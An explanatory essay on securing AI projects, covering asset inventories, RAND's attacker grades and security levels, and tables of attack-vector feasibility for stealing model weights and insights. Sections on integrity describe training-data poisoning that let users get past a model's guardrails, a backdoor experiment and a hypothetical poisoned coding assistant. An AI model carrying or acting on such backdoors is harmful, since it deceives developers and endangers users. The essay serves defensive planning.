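# How much security and secrecy an AI project needs against state and non-state adversaries

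## What security and secrecy mean for an AI project

An AI project is any organised effort to build or improve artificial intelligence systems, whether by a large company, a university laboratory, a government programme or a few people renting computers. Its assets are the things it produces that others may want to take, copy or alter. Security means making those assets hard to take or alter, while secrecy means limiting who knows about them. A project has to decide on each separately because they fail in different ways and have different drawbacks, though people often treat them as the same thing.

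### What building a model leaves behind

Most current projects build models by machine learning. A model learns its behaviour from data, whereas conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Developers choose an architecture, which is the model's structure before training, and gather a large body of data, often by scraping public websites or buying from commercial suppliers. Then they run training code on many specialised chips. The code repeatedly feeds examples through the model, measures the error in the output, and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce that error. Further rounds of training turn the result into a usable assistant or add particular skills.

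Model weights are the numbers that training produces. RAND, an American research organisation, studied their theft in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). According to the study, a frontier model, one that matches or beats the most capable models of its time, needs terabytes of storage. The study cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. They may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

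Training also produces code, data and know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), deals with the know-how. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. These insights range from techniques that take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement to tuning tricks that one researcher can explain to another in a few sentences. Experts at the study's workshop said that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

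A file of several terabytes sits on known machines, and its size makes copying easier to notice or prevent. An insight is spread over laptops, slides, chat messages and people's heads, so restricting access protects it far less effectively than it protects the file.

### Locks and hiding places

Bruce Schneier (1996), in the *Preface to the Second Edition* of the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, uses a letter in a safe to explain the difference between locking and hiding. If the owner hides the safe somewhere in New York and challenges other people to read the letter, they may fail only because they never find the safe. Schneier calls this obscurity. Suppose the owner instead hands over the safe, its design, and a hundred identical safes with their combinations for practice. If the best safecrackers in the world still cannot read the letter, the owner has security. The owner could also skip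 the safe and hide the letter under a floorboard, where it stays private until somebody lifts the board.

An AI project can have security or secrecy without much of the other. A company that sells access to a famous model but keeps the weights on closely guarded machines has security with little secrecy. An unknown start-up that stores its weights in an online folder behind a weak password has secrecy but hardly any security. The start-up may go years without a loss, but its protection ends once someone finds the folder, even by accident.

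Computer-security specialists tend to distrust obscurity, meaning protection that comes from adversaries not knowing that an asset exists or is worth taking. This distrust goes back to a principle of the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. *Security by Obscurity*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains the principle as saying that a cipher's designer should rely on keeping a numeric key secret, not on keeping the method secret. Keys make better secrets for two reasons. An owner can use different keys in different places, so losing one does limited damage, whereas changing the method everywhere is hard. The owner can also calculate how much effort it would take to guess a random key, but nobody can calculate the odds that an enemy will guess a method.

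The principle has limits that matter directly for AI. The Princeton post gives the example of a troopship crossing an ocean. The navy can't encrypt a ship, so it has to keep the route secret. *Security Through Obscurity*, from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, is more favourable to hiding, because it makes an attacker work harder and the probing it requires may reveal the attack. But it also warns against using secrecy as the primary protection, since little protection remains once the secret is out.

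A developer can protect model weights largely through security, by encrypting them, guarding the key and letting customers use the model without access to the file. Protecting an algorithmic insight depends more on secrecy, because researchers need it in readable form to work with it, and security measures therefore can't protect it completely.

### Existence, progress and method

A project can try to keep three different facts from outsiders: that it exists, how far it has got, and how its systems work.

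Hiding an AI project's existence protects it from adversaries who choose specific targets, but not from automated internet scans, which find badly protected servers regardless of who owns them. Secrecy also gets harder as the project grows, because a large training run needs chips, electricity and staff, and the people who supply these learn something about the project.

Information about progress covers what the current model can do and when the next one will be ready. A rival cannot use it to build anything new, but can learn from it whether to hurry, and a thief can learn when there is something worth stealing. Information about method covers the algorithmic insights, and leaking it gives the recipient some of the ability to build a model.

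Many commercial developers publicize their existence and progress but keep their methods secret. An academic group may publish its methods in full but say little about unfinished results. Calling a project secret is therefore useful only if it is clear which facts are secret, and from whom.

Learning one of the three facts can also help outsiders infer another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "observability" to mean how much outsiders can infer from a system's behaviour. Published test scores show progress, but combined with a model's outputs and response times, they may also reveal part of its architecture. A subtle training trick, by contrast, may leave no trace visible to outsiders. Secret methods give an advantage only until other researchers discover them independently, which can take weeks or years.

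### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security covers more than theft and leaks, and traditionally has three aims. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines them for American government agencies. Confidentiality means preserving authorised limits on who may see and disclose information. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction. Availability means timely and reliable access. Agencies rate the possible harm separately for each aim, as limited, serious, or severe to catastrophic. Separate ratings allow for a file that may be disastrous to alter even though disclosing it would do no harm.

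Stealing an AI project's weights breaches confidentiality, and flooding its data centre with traffic until it stops responding attacks availability. An attack on integrity leaves the developer with a model that no longer behaves as intended. The model might perform worse than it should, or contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a certain trigger. Integrity is the least familiar of the three, and Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that it gets too little attention from government and industry. Companies lose revenue during outages, so they have a commercial incentive to maintain availability, and confidentiality has had at least some systematic study.

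Such an attacker may never need to enter the developer's network. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories from which the Chinese company DeepSeek drew training data for its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an Anthropic experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A security tool can flag an altered line of code, but the effects of poisoned data are hard to find afterwards because they become part of the model's learned behaviour.

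Secrecy most directly protects confidentiality. It also helps integrity a little, because an adversary who knows how a developer filters its training data has a better chance of getting poisoned data past the filter. A developer that publishes its model's weights no longer needs to keep them confidential, but it still needs to know that nobody tampered with the model before release.

The aims can also conflict. Disconnecting a server from every network protects confidentiality but severely reduces availability, and RAND notes that commercial models normally have to stay reachable online, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. Both RAND studies concentrate on confidentiality, so a developer that scores well on their scales has shown that its assets are hard to steal, but has shown much less about whether they are hard to corrupt.

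### The vocabulary of threats

A threat model is a written judgement of which adversaries want which assets, what they can do, and what the loss would mean. Individuals can use one as well as large organisations. *Your Security Plan*, a guide for individuals from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, opens by calling it "impractical and exhausting" to protect all data from everything all the time. EFF's glossary entry *Threat model* advises people to concentrate on who might want their data, what those people might want from it and how they might get it. Writing the model down is useful largely because a project that records which threats it has chosen not to defend against can revisit that choice later.

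A targeted attack is an attack on an organisation chosen for what it holds. An untargeted attack, which RAND describes as "spray and pray", strikes whoever is exposed. How much protection is enough depends on which kind a project faces. An untargeted attacker who meets resistance will usually move on to an easier victim, so being somewhat better protected than other organisations helps a good deal. It helps much less against an attacker who wants one particular model, because attacking someone else wouldn't get them that model.

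An insider is a person with legitimate access who takes, leaks or damages assets, willingly or under pressure. The pressure may be a bribe or a threat to the person's family. Passwords and locked rooms do little to stop insiders, because they already have access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore judge authorisation by the transfer, so an employee who was entitled to read a document still acts without authorisation when passing it to an outsider. An employee who accidentally reveals information at a conference is not an insider in this sense, but the information still gets out, and the experts in their study regarded such careless talk as a major risk.

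In a supply-chain attack, the adversary reaches a target through the software, hardware or vendors it depends on. According to NIST's glossary entry *supply chain attack*, this can happen at any point in a system's life and can be used to steal data, disrupt operations or prepare access for later. AI developers are exposed because they build on large amounts of open-source software that other people maintain. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated attacks through software suppliers as feasible even for the least capable adversaries. They considered hardware tampering much harder because it takes physical access or relationships with manufacturers.

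A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix it. NIST's definition of *zero day attack* also covers flaws in hardware and firmware, the low-level software built into devices. The standard advice against known flaws is to install updates promptly, but this cannot help when no update exists. A project that expects zero-days therefore has to assume that some attackers will get in, and arrange its systems so that one breach does not expose everything.

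Real operations combine these methods. A foreign service might use a zero-day to enter a supplier's network, move from there into the developer's, and recruit an employee for the last step. A strong defence against one kind of attack is therefore little evidence that the project as a whole is secure.

### Why no single level of protection is right

Schneier begins the same preface by separating cryptography that stops a kid sister from reading your files from cryptography that stops major governments. The same files could need either kind, depending on who must be kept out. *Common Cyber Attacks*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), likewise says that the harm to a business depends on both the openings it leaves and the attacker's capabilities. RAND grades attackers from an amateur with $1,000 to a state's top-priority operation with up to $1 billion, and defines five security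 levels to match. Whether a project is secure can therefore be judged only for a particular asset and adversary.

Protection costs money and makes a project slower and less open, so protecting against a state that has no interest in the project is wasteful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that the measures for protecting insights at SL1 and SL2 are mostly good practice and add little burden to daily work. The constraints become noticeable at SL3. At SL4 and SL5 they are likely to change how the whole organisation operates, with isolated facilities, intensive vetting of staff, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Projects may be unable to implement some of those measures without government help. Researchers work more slowly when they are not allowed to talk to other teams, and science loses the results they would otherwise have published.

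Waiting until the threat is obvious is also risky, because secure buildings and vetting programmes can take years to set up, and a laboratory of no interest today may hold something that a state wants before those protections are ready. RAND's framework describes what it would probably take to protect a given insight from a given class of adversary, and leaves each organisation to decide whether that protection is worthwhile. One developer might reasonably choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for weights and SL2 for insights, if it thinks adversaries are more likely to target the weights.

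To decide how much security and secrecy it needs, an AI project first lists what it holds and what each item would be worth to a thief, because who would try to steal an asset depends on what it is. It next grades its adversaries by capability and checks those grades against past attacks and leaks. A small or young organisation then has to ask whether anyone would single it out. The project can then choose security measures, starting with those against criminals, opportunists and insiders before moving on to state intelligence services, and compare its actual security with the threat it faces. It makes decisions about secrecy and its drawbacks last, because how much it still has to hide depends on how well it can protect its assets.

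## Listing what could be stolen and what it would be worth to a thief

A project can build its list of assets by following one model from the first idea to the finished product. At each step, someone writes down what the work used, what it produced, and which people and machines now have a copy. EN 304 223, an AI security standard from ETSI, a European standards organisation, includes "Identify, track and protect the assets" among its principles, and a separate principle covers documenting data, models and prompts. For a company that develops language models, a first draft might look like this:

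| Asset | Where copies tend to be | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Training and serving machines, backups, versions saved partway through training | Run the model or adapt it |
| Algorithmic insights | Code, documents, slides, chat messages, people's memories | Build better or cheaper models |
| Training data | Storage servers, suppliers' systems | Train a similar model |
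| Code | Shared repositories, laptops | Save engineering time, look for insights and security flaws |
| Plans and experiment records | Documents, meeting notes, staff | Anticipate launches, avoid dead ends |
| Knowledge of progress | Staff, outside testers, suppliers | Decide whether to hurry, or when to steal |

Training data should have more than one entry in the list. RAND (2024) gave it lower priority than weights partly because developers often scrape or buy it, and so don't have exclusive control of it. That reasoning applies to raw web text, but less to data that developers have cleaned, generated with other models or commissioned from experts. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post from a research group that tracks AI trends, argues that better data may explain most of the gains usually credited to algorithms, though its author is not sure the numbers support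 this. A thief may therefore gain little from a copy of the web but a great deal from the rules for filtering it.

Records of failed experiments belong on the list too. A researcher who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, cited by Epoch AI, says many techniques that look good in small tests disappoint in large ones. Large tests are expensive, and a rival who knows which techniques failed can skip testing them.

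Governments as well as competitors want to know how far an AI project has progressed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the AI developer's CEO recommended that the US government test AI models for national security risks, and said such testing could also measure what adversaries' models can do. Outsiders can only test a model they can use, so a spy's report on an unreleased model would give them information they couldn't get by testing.

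Next to each asset, the project notes what a thief would gain and what the owner or the public would lose. The gain and the loss can differ greatly. A model that helps people make biological weapons might earn a thief very little but still put many lives at risk, and RAND counts danger to the public as a reason in itself to secure weights. Estimating the thief's gain helps the project predict who will try to steal the asset, and estimating the possible loss helps it decide how much to spend on protection.

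### Why weights come first and insights are harder to guard

RAND's 2024 study dealt with weights before other assets partly because of the risk. Weights combine the computing power, data and research that make a model expensive to build. A rival would have to pay for all of that to reproduce them, but a thief pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

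The second reason was that weights are easier to guard than most of the alternatives. Programs use them constantly, but hardly anyone needs to read or copy the whole file. Many more people need to know the architecture, and an engineer can steal it by memorizing it.

Insights have the same weakness as architecture, often to a greater degree. RAND's SL2 benchmark for weights keeps the file on servers and off laptops, which rules out many ways of stealing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in RAND's 2026 study, consider it extremely difficult and possibly infeasible to isolate insights completely. They list 44 methods of attack, including six they added specifically for insights, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or drawing a researcher out in conversation. Methods like these can be enough to steal an insight, whereas a thief who uses them against weights usually still has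 to copy the file.

A model can take far longer to steal over a network than a written description of an idea. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which takes about 2.2 hours to move at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second. A thief with the slower connection would have to go unnoticed for three months to take a one-terabyte model, and for well over a year to take a five-terabyte one. A 500-word description of an idea is roughly 3 kilobytes. It would cross the slower connection in a fraction of a second, and one person could tell it to another in under four minutes. Someone who can walk out with a portable drive avoids the network limit altogether.

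Weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so a project whose weights are stolen should assume that the thief has also gained some of its insights.

### Six properties of an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe each insight by six properties. An insight might be, for example, that a team's models learn faster when they see training examples in a particular order. Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily an insight could leak, and transferability and shelf life affect how much an adversary would want it.

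An insight's size is its complexity, which determines how much a thief would have to take. Anyone can remember a rule like "short documents first", but a scheduling system of 30,000 lines of code is harder to steal and probably harder to use. A project can't assume that its most important insights are also its biggest, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend.

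Access covers everyone who needs the insight to do their job. Five people may have discovered the rule, but the engineers who run the training, and perhaps a contractor who prepares the data, also need it, and each of them adds to the risk.

Medium means where the insight is held. The rule might exist in code, in an internal write-up and in the heads of the people who found it. A thief could copy the code, steal the document or get one of those people to reveal it, and closing one route leaves the others open.

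This rule probably has low observability, since outsiders can hardly infer the order of training examples from the finished system. By contrast, the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, was easy to notice and imitate once such models were on sale. A developer can hide an insight of that kind only until release. Outsiders can also use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without learning the insight behind them.

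Transferability is how well the insight works on other model families, chips, tasks, or types of data, such as images instead of text. If it helps only on the team's unusual hardware, few thieves will want it.

Shelf life is how long the insight stays valuable to those who have it. A better technique or independent discovery can end it. Both are hard to predict, but an insight into a problem that twenty laboratories are working on is unlikely to stay exclusive for long.

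### What the thief needs to make use of it

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, and can train them further for a particular purpose without doing any research. But the thief gets only one model, and newer ones will overtake it.

A stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds from then on, although it doesn't give them a model to run. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole it before publication could have made any language model they trained much more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who give this example, therefore rate some insights as strategically more valuable, in some respects, than any single model.

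That holds only for a thief with enough computing power, data and skilled engineers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimate the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. That hardware also served other projects, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that finding a recipe can cost far more than using it once. A thief with the complete recipe could skip much of the research but would still have to do the final run.

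*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much proprietary methods contribute to performance. It compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separates the effect of the computing power used in training (compute) from the effects of general progress and of each developer's own methods. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. Among smaller models, some developers got the same performance with up to 61 times less compute than others. A thief with little compute is therefore unlikely to reach the frontier by stealing methods, but those methods could help a great deal with building a small, cheap model.

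The 61-fold figure probably overstates the advantage a thief could gain from a stolen document, because Mertens and colleagues count good datasets, help from larger "teacher" models and engineering skill as part of a developer's advantage. They also found that efficiency varied more than 40-fold between models from the same company, so even companies that have the know-how get uneven results from it.

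Some insights are worth more to a thief who already has a lot of compute. In an experiment described by Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient than the LSTM, an older architecture, in a very small training run, and 26 times more efficient in a run 30 times larger. Both runs were tiny by commercial standards, so the exact numbers may not carry over to large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also concludes that algorithmic progress so far has favoured large-scale training, but suggests that this may be partly because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that worked at scale.

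Other insights take few resources to use. Techniques for improving a model after its main training, for example, are often inexpensive enough for a small group to apply to a model that anyone can download. A thief who has no use for an insight can sell it, so the list should record what each insight would be worth to the best-equipped likely buyer, even if the most likely thief is an employee with a laptop.

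### Measuring an insight in money and months

An algorithmic insight that gives a 1.5-fold gain in compute efficiency lets a developer get the same result with two-thirds of the compute. That would save about $67 million on a $200 million training run and $100 million on a $300 million one. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that many algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking for government help against espionage at the time, which gave him a reason to choose a high figure, but these savings make it plausible.

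Comparing the same gain with the general rate of progress converts it into time. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues express this as a roughly threefold gain each year. At that rate, general progress takes 12 × log(1.5) ÷ log(3), or about 4.4, months to deliver a 1.5-fold gain, so stealing the insight would put a developer that far ahead of an otherwise identical one.

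Newer estimates of the rate disagree widely. Epoch AI's post on the drivers of progress now gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold, the insight is worth 2.1 months; across that range, its worth runs from 7 months down to about 5 weeks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 3.22-fold, which gives 4.2 months, but that figure is based on the falling price of running models, not the cost of training them. Estimates vary so much partly because developers seldom disclose how much compute they used, and partly because models soon reach the top score on any one test, which makes long-run comparisons difficult. A project can't estimate the insight's worth much more precisely than "a few months, possibly less."

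This figure measures the size of a thief's lead, not how long it lasts. The thief may lose the whole lead on the day somebody publishes the insight. Any one insight also saves a thief less time when the whole field is progressing faster. The insights on today's list can therefore hardly justify a secure building that takes two years to finish, but the insights the project expects to have when the building opens may justify it more easily.

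### Tampering as a separate loss

An adversary can do serious damage without stealing anything, so the list should also record who could alter each asset and how the project would find out. Considering alteration adds items to the list that nobody would bother to steal.

In May 2025, someone at Elon Musk's company xAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that its chatbot Grok receives before each conversation. Grok then brought up theories about "white genocide" in its responses on the social network X. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. A system prompt is short and easy to leave off an inventory, but everyone who uses the product sees its effects.

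ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accused a doctoral intern of tampering with the code of a model-training project in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with resource allocation. Nobody accused the intern of stealing anything. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company sought 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages and said that its official projects were unaffected. Fortune (2024) reported that social media posts put the damage as high as $10 million.

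Banerjee and Aarne use "sabotage" for attacks that make a model or its training worse, and "subversion" for attacks that make a model serve the attacker. They expect ordinary performance tests to catch most sabotage of finished models. Some subversion, such as a crude political slant, is fairly easy to detect, but a backdoor can stay dormant while the developer tests the model.

How much an attacker gains from subverting a model depends mostly on who uses it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a foreign intelligence service that poisons the training data of a popular coding assistant so that it writes subtle security flaws into American software. The developer discovers this nine months later. By then banks, government agencies and defence contractors have used the assistant for nearly all their new code, and they have to replace that code because they can't tell which parts are safe. The scenario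 is deliberately extreme, but it shows why a developer can't estimate the damage from tampering by counting only its own losses.

### Assets that are already public

Some entries need no secrecy, such as publicly released model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also leave out general knowledge, such as the standard method for adjusting a model's weights during training, unless a developer has built it into a proprietary implementation. A start-up that adapts a downloadable model therefore doesn't need to protect the original weights from theft and can concentrate on its own additions, such as customer data and the adapted version of the model.

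Tampering remains a risk to the downloaded model and to the open-source code that the start-up relies on. Publication can help against it. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reports that xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the Grok incident so that the public could review every change. The prompts were no longer secret, but more people could watch for unauthorised edits.

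### How the list goes wrong

The easiest mistake in making an inventory is to forget copies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an imaginary laboratory with a valuable training recipe. A researcher on another team asks how the recipe depends on the data. A colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher downloads it to a laptop. The inventory still lists one recipe in one repository, and nobody can find out how many copies exist. Internal AI tools can create more copies, since a coding assistant with broad access may show restricted material to people without permission to see it.

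A list of what could be stolen is incomplete if it covers only the developer's own machines, because suppliers hold copies too. In 2026, attackers used a poisoned version of LiteLLM, an open-source library, to breach Mercor, a start-up that provides training data to AI companies including Meta. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach may have exposed methods for training leading models as well as personal data.

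Lists that count only files leave out what people know. An employee who resigns can return the laptop, delete every document, and still remember which approach worked. A list is more useful if it also names the people who could explain each important insight from memory, including those who have left.

Projects may also make the mistake of valuing an asset by what they put into it. A technique that took a year to develop is worth almost nothing to a thief if a rival has just published it, while a discovery made in an afternoon might save the thief tens of millions of dollars. An insight can lose its value within weeks, so if the project reviews its list only once a year, people will soon be guarding things that no longer matter. Marking everything as critical is also a mistake, because staff then can't tell which few items most need protection.

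## Grading adversaries by what they can do

A project can guess from its inventory who might want each asset. It also has to judge what they could do, because a student, a ransomware gang and an intelligence service might all want the same model weights. RAND's five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, grade each operation by the people, time, money and other resources behind it, so the same adversary can appear at several grades. A capable hacking group that tries one trick on thousands of companies is running an OC2 operation, even if it could mount an OC3 operation against a company it singled out.

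### The five grades and the five levels

RAND defines each grade by the largest operation it includes. In the table, "infrastructure" means what attackers already have when they begin, such as servers and attack tools.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the organisation |
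| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has the access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
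| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

These figures are ceilings, and the gaps between them are uneven. Suppose a rival company pays two hackers $200,000 to spend three months breaking into a laboratory. The operation exceeds every OC2 limit, so it counts as OC3, though it has only a fifth of the people and money that OC3 allows. OC5 covers an even wider range, from just over $10 million to $1 billion.

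Most countries can mount nothing more capable than an OC4 operation, as Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 study, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. For the few most capable countries, OC4 operations are routine, and RAND estimates that each can run more than 100 a year. A hundred operations at the upper limit of OC4 would take 10,000 people and $1 billion. Both figures look within reach of a great power. The US Department of Defense had at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and in 2023 the FBI's director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable countries care about most.

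Each security level takes its number from the grade of attack it should stop:

- SL1 can likely stop amateur attempts.
- SL2 can likely stop most professional opportunistic efforts.
- SL3 can likely stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions.
- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the top institutions.

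The wording is weaker for SL5 because RAND's experts were much less sure that anything would work. In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach that level. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo reports giving the US government and leading developers recommendations for data centres that could withstand even the most capable states, but still calls protecting large systems against such states extremely difficult. In their talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo, who both co-wrote the 2024 study, say that SL3 broadly means security against everyone except states and that SL5 is what a developer would need against China.

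RAND also gives each level a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures a system at that level would probably need. The level itself describes a result, so a developer could carry out every measure on the SL3 list badly and still lose its weights to a gang, or could reach SL3 with somewhat different measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the same five grades of attack for algorithmic insights but lengthen the lists, so the SL3 list for insights includes everything on the SL3 list for weights.

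### Why insiders share a grade with criminal syndicates

RAND puts a researcher with a grudge and a ransomware gang in the same category, OC3, because stopping either takes a comparable investment, though the measures needed only partly overlap. The researcher has less money and usually less hacking skill than the gang, but already has a badge, a password and some idea of where everything is.

Another reason, which Nevo gave 80,000 Hours, is that the insider and the syndicate can both get past a project's first line of defence. The insider is already behind it, and a syndicate at this grade may have a zero-day that gets it through. Barriers further in therefore help against both.

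SL2 covers only outsiders, so a developer that has reached it may still have little protection against its own staff. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The SL3 benchmark combines measures against insiders with measures against outside gangs. A project that has good reason to worry about only one of these threats could omit some of the measures, but it should then say which threat it has covered rather than call itself SL3.

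### How RAND made the grades

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government national security specialists, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations, and two insider-threat specialists. RAND combined their views with published reports, first to define the grades and then to list the ways to steal weights.

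The list has 38 attack vectors, each a single technique that brings a thief closer to the asset. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that somebody had used it successfully in the real world. It also included vectors that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few advanced ones that several experts said states had used, although there was no public evidence of that use.

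RAND sorted the attack vectors into nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials such as passwords, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (wiretaps, for example), physical access, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence, which means recruiting, pressuring or planting people.

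The 2026 study of insights by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on individual interviews with eight experts and a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco with 20 participants, half of whom contributed remotely in their own time. Its 44 vectors fall into the same nine categories as the 38 in the older list. Conventional hacking accounts for only 10 vectors, down from 15, while human intelligence, physical access and unusual access to data together account for 25, up from 15. The counts depend partly on how finely someone divides a category, but the shift makes sense because insights leak so easily through people.

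The two studies also scored their vectors differently. In 2024, experts estimated how likely each attack was to succeed, and RAND settled on a rough average. For the 2026 study, experts gave each vector a yes-or-no rating, and the researchers combined these ratings and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score in 2026 may reflect how many experts thought an attack feasible more than how often it would work. The researchers compared the scores with similar ones for the defences and used the gaps to find levels that were too weak or too strong. Their list of tables includes no counterpart to the 2024 score table, so a project that needs numbers for particular vectors must use the older study.

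### What a feasibility score means

In RAND's 2024 table, each score stands for a fifth of the probability range. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. These are nine of the 38 rows:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Known flaws in software that nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
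| Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Side channels (clues such as a machine's emissions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The probability is for one operation against one target. RAND assumes that the target is an average technology company with only the common protections of SL1. The exception is when a vector exists to defeat a particular defence, in which case RAND assumes the company has that defence. The probability should be lower for a better-protected company.

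RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker get to the weights, even if other steps remain. If a theft needs three independent steps and each has a 70% chance of success, all three succeed only about 34% of the time. But an attacker who fails at one step can often try another route, so there is no simple way to calculate the chance of losing the weights from these scores.

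The number of vectors an attacker can plausibly use rises most between OC2 and OC3. An OC1 operation has better than a 20% chance with 10 of the 38 vectors, an OC2 operation with 15, OC3 with 29, OC4 with 37 and OC5 with all 38. Reliability rises later. No vector scores 5 for OC1 or OC2, but two do for OC3, nine for OC4 and 20 for OC5. A project that prepares for syndicates and insiders as well as lone professionals therefore has many more kinds of attack to consider. If it also prepares for top-priority state operations, it faces few new kinds but has to expect many attacks to work.

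Part of the jump at OC3 comes from the way RAND scored that grade. Under its guidance, each score represents whichever actor in the grade is best at the attack, so a score might describe an insider in one row and a gang in the next. (A note under the table is inconsistent with this, as it refers to an "arbitrary" actor.) The scores also describe 2024. RAND marked seven vectors, including social engineering and password cracking, as liable to change very rapidly, and AI-assisted attackers may since have made some of those scores too low.

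### Attacks open to anyone and attacks open only to states

Three vectors score 3 even for OC1: tricking staff, exploiting unpatched software, and using exposed passwords or keys. An amateur therefore has roughly an even chance of succeeding with each of them against an average company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly found several vectors that their experts considered feasible at every grade. Their examples also include badly configured systems and former employees. These attacks take almost no technical skill because they rely mainly on the defender's mistakes.

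The 2026 experts believe that even amateurs can attack through software suppliers, whereas OC1 scored only 1 for tampering with outside code in 2024. The change in scoring method may explain some of this difference. So may the change in asset, since poisoned software on one researcher's laptop could be enough to steal an insight but probably not the weights. These attacks may also have become easier.

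The skill an attack requires can fall quickly once someone turns the technique into a product. Lahav and Nevo give the example of a USB cable that can take control of the computer it is plugged into. The cable is on public sale for $180, so an OC1 attacker could afford five.

At the other end, RAND counts eight vectors that are probably infeasible for the three lower grades but feasible for OC4 or OC5. They appear to be:

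- planting a job candidate
- using leverage over the organisation as a whole
- getting past physical access controls
- breaking into protected hardware
- reading side channels
- hiding backdoors in the products or methods that control access
- working out a model's weights from its answers
- armed break-ins

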